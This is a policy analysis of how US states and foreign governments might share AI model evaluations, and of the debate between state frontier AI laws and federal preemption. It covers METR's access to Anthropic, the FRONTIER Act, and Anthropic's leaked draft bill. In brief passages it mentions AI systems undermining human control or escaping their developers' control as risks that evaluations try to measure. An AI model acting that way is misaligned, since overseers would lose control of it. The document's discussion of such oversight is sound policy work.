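Anthropic removed nothing from that review, but for the November assessment it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its broad conclusions about risk.

A foreign regulator that accepted METR's conclusion would be trusting METR's judgment of evidence the regulator could not read, much as foreign buyers of certified security products trust the certifier's judgment.

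Outside evaluators are getting better access to AI developers. Anthropic announced in October that it had started to give a METR team access similar to that of its employees, and that METR would publish the results of its assessments. A government could ask for the same access for its own staff, or require developers to let an approved evaluator answer the government's questions in private. This would be harder between countries. For example, the US export directive on two Anthropic models would have made it difficult for a European institute to check an American test of either one.

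### Results, evaluators and safety judgments

A government could accept another jurisdiction's raw test results, the competence of its evaluators, or its judgment that a model is safe enough. Each requires more trust than the one before.

| | Between US states | Between countries |
|---|---|---|
| **Raw results** | Easy, but saves little | Feasible with full records |
| **An evaluator's competence** | Feasible once more than one state requires audits | Needs common checks on evaluators |
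| **A judgment that a model is safe enough** | Currently has no legal use | Unlikely for the most dangerous abilities |

Developers can already send the same raw results to California, New York and Illinois, because none of the three states' laws prescribes a particular test that a state could insist on repeating. Accepting another country's evaluation could save more work, especially if each government begins to run its own tests before release. The accepting government would need the logs, the settings, the exact version of the model and a measure of the uncertainty in the results. It could then rerun a sample of the tasks, which takes less work than repeating the whole evaluation and would expose large errors.

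Only institutes that can run the model have that option. Kenya has staff who can write tests and check answers in Kiswahili, but it has no documented role in running the models. If it doubted a British result, it might have to ask Britain to repeat the work. The right to refuse a foreign test protects members of the older schemes, but it protects a government much less if that government cannot run a replacement test.

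Accepting an *evaluator's competence* would let one organization test or audit for several governments. Illinois will require audits from 2028, but states can't share auditors this way until a second state requires audits too. If New York did, for example, it could accept auditors who met Illinois's conditions. A federal system for approving auditors, which some proposals include, would make this unnecessary. States have fairly similar stakes, though California has somewhat more to lose if strict auditors slow down companies based there.

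Countries would first have to agree on who inspects evaluators and what the inspectors look for. One organization can already apply similar methods to several developers. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes METR's assessment of the risk from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Governments that trusted METR could each use such a report, as five regulators use one audit of a medical device factory. But they would be relying on a single small organization, and an error in its methods would affect them all.

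States have little use for another state's *judgment that a model is safe enough*, because none of the three frontier laws calls for the state to make one. Such judgments matter more between countries, since a government that restricts dangerous models has to decide how dangerous is too dangerous. They are the hardest to accept because they combine a measurement with a decision about how much risk is tolerable. A country could accept another's finding that a model succeeds on 12 percent of hacking tasks, but think the other country's 15 percent threshold is too high for its own poorly defended hospitals.

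Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no established way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. She doubts that anyone can develop safety standards while safety judgments rest on evidence that outsiders cannot examine. METR's October conclusion also applied to particular models and depended mostly on their limited abilities, so a country that accepted it could not extend it to a more capable successor.

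A judgment made in one country may not suit another. The network found that safeguards vary by language, so a model that American testers find safe in English may be less safe in Telugu. Governments also have different interests. The United States has an industry to protect and may regard a model's hacking ability as a military asset, while a country that only imports the model bears the risk without those benefits.

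## Voluntary coordination or a federal rule

Congress could align AI rules with one statute, without waiting for each state to agree. The case for leaving the work to the states rests on five premises, which its supporters seldom set out in full:

1. Differences between state AI laws are costly, so states have a reason to remove them.
2. States want the same rule strongly enough to give up some of their own preferences.
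3. The texts stay aligned as AI changes.
4. States can obtain the expertise to apply their rules.
5. Alignment comes in time to prevent serious harm.

The argument fails if any of its premises is false, but that wouldn't show that Congress would do better. The federal government would also have to pass a law, keep it up to date with the technology and find expert staff.

### The size and cost of the patchwork

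In March 2026 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, cited 1,200 state AI bills and complained that the states were going in fifty different directions. Hayden (2026) disputes this in *Patchwork or Consensus*, a memo for the Institute for Family Studies. Of 1,136 AI bills in 2025, legislatures enacted 136, and only 26 of those regulated AI companies directly. Hayden also reviewed 276 state laws from 2023 to 2025 and found 33, in 12 states, that put duties on companies that build or use AI. Many of the others had different purposes, such as funding university courses or wildfire forecasting.

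The figures stop at the end of 2025, so they exclude the Illinois frontier law and much other activity in 2026. A count also gives every law equal weight, although one strict law in a large state can change what companies do everywhere. The R Street Institute (2025), a think tank that supports preemption, calls this the "Sacramento effect".

R Street cites an estimate that Colorado's 2024 law on discrimination by automated systems would eliminate 40,000 jobs and reduce output by $7 billion by 2030. According to Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Colorado never enforced that law and has since replaced it with a milder one. The estimate also measures the burden of a strict law, not the burden of differences between state laws.

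Suppose a developer would spend $2 million a year complying with California's frontier law alone and $2.5 million complying with California's, New York's and Illinois's. The differences among the laws would then cost it $500,000 a year. An equally strict federal rule would save it that amount, while a ban on state rules with nothing in their place would save it the whole $2.5 million. Citing the larger figure is therefore an argument for less regulation rather than for uniform regulation.

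The first premise is therefore true but weak for frontier AI. R Street has a better case on everyday uses of AI, where states disagree about what counts as "high-risk" and who counts as a "developer". Small businesses that build products on other companies' models have to work through these differences without large legal departments. But if differences among the frontier laws cost little, the argument for a federal rule on frontier AI has to rest on safety.

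### Whether states want one rule and can keep it

Hayden thinks the state laws show a growing consensus on transparency, safety and accountability. But legislators can share these aims without agreeing on a common text. Only three states have enacted frontier safety laws, and some legislators in other states prefer bills that limit regulation.

However, a state without a rule creates no conflict with California's. The limits on regulation ALEC promotes restrain governments, so they don't force a developer to break one state's law to obey another's. The parties also agree on some of the substance. Stanciuc describes principles that governors announced in November, which call for independent safety reviews of advanced models and reports of serious incidents. Those are close to what Illinois requires, though announcing a principle is much easier for a governor than funding enforcement. The second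 premise holds for a few core duties and probably for little else.

The third premise is harder to defend. State privacy laws copied from one bill diverged within a few years, and the agencies that advise on the three frontier laws will recommend changes in different years. Defenders of the states can answer that federal statutes become outdated too. Under the FRONTIER Act, the House bill of July 2026, the Commerce Department would review its rules on safety frameworks every year and its coverage thresholds at least every two years. But it could only raise the thresholds, so if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computation, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

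States could give an agency similar power to update details, as New York has partly done. Without that power or a compact, the texts of their laws will probably diverge.

### Expertise and time

Illinois requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence" and to follow generally accepted standards. Bullock, who studies AI law, notes that the statute gives no agency explicit power to define those terms. Developers choose and pay their auditors, so he expects auditors to compete to cause them the least trouble. California's law has a similar weakness, since Elon Musk's xAI can comply by publishing a safety framework that describes its practices only generally. Bullock thinks the Commerce Department could write and enforce detailed rules because it has run complex programs for decades.

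That argument concerns what the department could do, but its recent record on AI is poor. It missed a March 2026 presidential deadline for reviewing state AI laws, and Bullock himself notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has been skeptical of AI safety concerns. States could hire outside evaluators or share a team. They can probably get enough expertise to check filings and enforce companies' promises, but not enough to write test standards for the whole industry.

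Bullock also thinks AI could have extremely serious consequences for national security within ten years, and possibly within two, and that the federal government must start building expertise now. But the states have the better record so far on the fifth premise. They passed three frontier AI laws within a year, whereas Congress had passed only one major AI bill since ChatGPT appeared in 2022, according to Lawfare, a website on law and national security.

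The states have acted quickly, but their laws mostly require disclosure. None of the three laws lets a state stop a dangerous release, so they would do more to help officials notice a crisis than end it.

### The White House order and its opponents

President Trump's executive order of December 11, 2025 called for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. It singled out Colorado's AI law, which the administration said would force models to produce false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. The order also called for a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, according to Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026). It threatened to withhold some funding under a $42.5 billion broadband program from states with AI laws the Commerce Department judged onerous.

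Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, checked the results six months later and found that only the Justice Department had met its deadline. Its task force had one success, in Colorado, where xAI sued the state on April 9 and the department joined the case two weeks later. The state's attorney general agreed that same day to pause enforcement, and the court blocked it three days later.

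Jung, a lawyer at the pro-market group TechFreedom, doubts that lawsuits can do much more, because each one challenges a single law, which the plaintiff has to prove invalid. In Colorado, the government also relied on a private company to bring the case. Lawsuits can remove a state's law but can't give the other states a common one. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt state laws that impose "undue burdens".

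R Street would rather have Congress act than the president. It argues that the framers of the Constitution gave Congress power over interstate commerce because the states' trade disputes had damaged the economy, and that Congress later protected national markets for railroads, medicines and the internet. States would keep rules that apply to everyone, such as fraud and civil rights laws. Where Congress leaves an AI issue to the states, R Street wants a working group in the Commerce Department to help them write common definitions.

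State officials of both parties have resisted losing their powers. In 2025, while Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, 40 attorneys general signed a letter calling it "wholly destructive of reasonable state efforts to prevent known harms", as *Bipartisan Coalition of State AGs Oppose Federal Effort* (2025) reports. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, reads the vote as a clear rejection of federal efforts to impose it. The vote is weaker evidence of opposition to a federal rule that would put something in place of the state laws. The governors are open to such a rule if Congress works with them and is careful about overriding state law.

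Some safety groups would accept preemption on conditions. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) sets these out in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. A federal law would need mandatory standards set by the government, tests before release, a fair procedure for stopping dangerous models, and independent checks on developers. Even then, ARI would let it displace state law only on the functions that Congress had taken over. If a law did not meet these conditions, ARI would oppose any preemption of state frontier laws.

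### Federal proposals in December 2026

None of the main federal proposals is a binding law.

| Proposal | Main content | State laws it would displace | What it would leave to the states |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Great American AI Act** (draft, June) | Published safety frameworks; licensed auditors every six months | Laws specifically regulating model development, for three years | Rules on the use and sale of AI, and development again after three years |
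| **FRONTIER Act** (bill, July) | Yearly audits; licensed assessors for the largest developers; emergency orders | New duties on developers about catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, with no end date | Child safety, use of AI, state purchasing, and a share in enforcement |
| **Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities** (September) | Voluntary pledges by leading companies and the White House | None | Everything |
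| **Anthropic's draft** (leaked in October) | Registered evaluators; government power to block a model in narrow cases | Some state AI laws | Unclear until Anthropic revises it |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), its transparency and audit duties would expire after three years, along with its freeze on state laws. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the draft adopted California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents instead of the 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois.

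Much of the criticism concerned the phrase "specifically regulating the development" of a model. Bullock thinks courts would consider a state law's effect as well as its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California restriction on pork sales because it effectively dictated how federally regulated slaughterhouses operated. By the same reasoning, a state ban on selling untested models could count as a rule on development. Bullock expects the draft to displace part of a Texas law against building AI systems meant to produce child sexual abuse material, and perhaps some child-safety rules for chatbots. He called the draft the best federal framework so far but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed its preemption.

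The sponsors of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) narrowed its preemption of state law, according to *AI transparency bill introduced in US House with narrowed preemption* (Whitford, 2026). The act lists the subjects on which states may not impose new duties, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets.

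The bill would still preempt state rules for more models than it regulates. Its duties apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but it would bar states from imposing disclosure or audit duties about catastrophic risk on the developer of any AI model. As worded, it would stop Ohio from imposing such duties on the developer of a model trained with 10^25 operations, even though no federal duty would apply to that model.

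ARI objects to the timing, because preemption would start at once while a market for licensed assessors would take years to develop. If the bill became law on March 1, 2027, California could no longer require a developer to follow its published framework, but the developer would have until March 1, 2028 to publish one under the federal law. Congress could close this gap by keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal duty begins.

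Under the FRONTIER Act, the states would mainly coordinate as enforcers. A state attorney general could opt in to receive reports and sue developers that broke the federal law. If the US attorney general then sued over the same violations, the state's case would have to wait.

The bill went to committee on July 23, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Bills expire when a Congress ends, so its sponsors will have to start again in January unless it passes within weeks. Some Democrats had already rejected the June draft, which a House Democratic commission said "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". But Senator Ted Cruz, who wants to cut state AI laws, will lose the chair of the Senate Commerce Committee when Democrats take control.

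According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk above the state laws' thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report such a risk within 72 hours of completing their assessment.

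Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Anthropic's draft bill would make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Anthropic's head of federal affairs as saying that the text went to a small number of congressional offices and did not contain everything the company wanted. After a backlash, Anthropic promised to revise the bill, including its wording on state laws, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

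Companies accept the Joint Commitment voluntarily, so it takes no power away from the states. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes it as a path to self-regulation but thinks it leaves important questions open. The commitment would probably not satisfy the equivalence clauses in the state laws unless a federal agency turned its terms into guidance.

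### Mixed designs

Congress could set a *federal minimum*, which applies everywhere and lets states be stricter. This is the simplest alternative to leaving the states alone or replacing their laws. If Congress required incident reports within 72 hours, Ohio would gain a rule, California's 15-day limit would stop mattering, and New York could still shorten its own deadline to 48 hours. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, takes this approach for child and consumer protection. A minimum closes gaps but still lets states add different requirements, so it appeals more to safety groups than to developers.

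Congress could instead preempt state laws but exempt any state that enacts an agreed text, as it did for electronic signatures. That text would be hard to keep current. If Congress named the Illinois act as it stood in 2027, and Illinois later improved its definition of an incident, Illinois would lose its exemption. Congress could let the Commerce Department approve updates, but that would give the department a veto over the states' wording.

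A third option is *federal support for state agreements*. Congress could attach conditions to grants, as it did for child support, or consent in advance to compacts on frontier AI. Advance consent costs nothing, but grants might persuade states that would otherwise leave the work to California. The Great American AI Act would have given the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year, more than six times the $15 million budget of the hypothetical state commission described earlier.

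If Congress offered new grants for AI oversight with a condition attached, states could decide whether to accept the condition. The December order instead sought to use money from an existing broadband program to punish states for laws they had already passed.

A federal minimum would be the easiest of these to write because the three state laws already share core provisions. The other two designs would do more to keep state laws aligned, but they need an agreed text or a compact that nobody has drafted.

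### Testing for national security

States are least equipped to assess the most serious AI risks. To judge whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a power grid, testers may need classified information about weapons, defenses and likely attackers. They also need secure facilities. The June executive order gave the National Security Agency the lead in voluntary testing of models' hacking abilities, and no state has a comparable agency.

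States could require developers to submit to outside tests if federal law allowed it. But if the results were classified, state officials could see only a summary and would have to trust it. Even ARI, which wants states to keep most of their powers, treats hacking, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control as clearly connected to national security. These areas cover most of what the state frontier laws define as catastrophic risk, so a federal law strong enough to meet ARI's conditions could displace the core of those state laws.

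Federal control has its own problems. The June export directive on Anthropic's models forced the company to withdraw Fable 5 from the public altogether. According to Bullock, the government was caught by surprise, used powers not designed for AI, and gave the company no due process. ARI reports that the administration also asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, and calls the result a de facto licensing scheme.

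The FRONTIER Act would replace improvisation with a set procedure. The commerce secretary could suspend a model for 45 days on a preliminary finding, then for renewable periods of 90 days on a full written finding. The developer could get a hearing and go to court. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. States could not issue such orders, but the power would be of little use to them, since a model blocked only in Illinois would still be available in Ohio and a thief could use a stolen copy anywhere.

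States need to know about the dangers that federal testers find. If testers found that a new model could disable the control systems of water plants, for example, local officials would have to protect the plants. According to Trahan's summary, the bill provides for sharing reports with state attorneys general who ask for them. The summary does not mention state emergency agencies, which receive the incident reports in California and Illinois.
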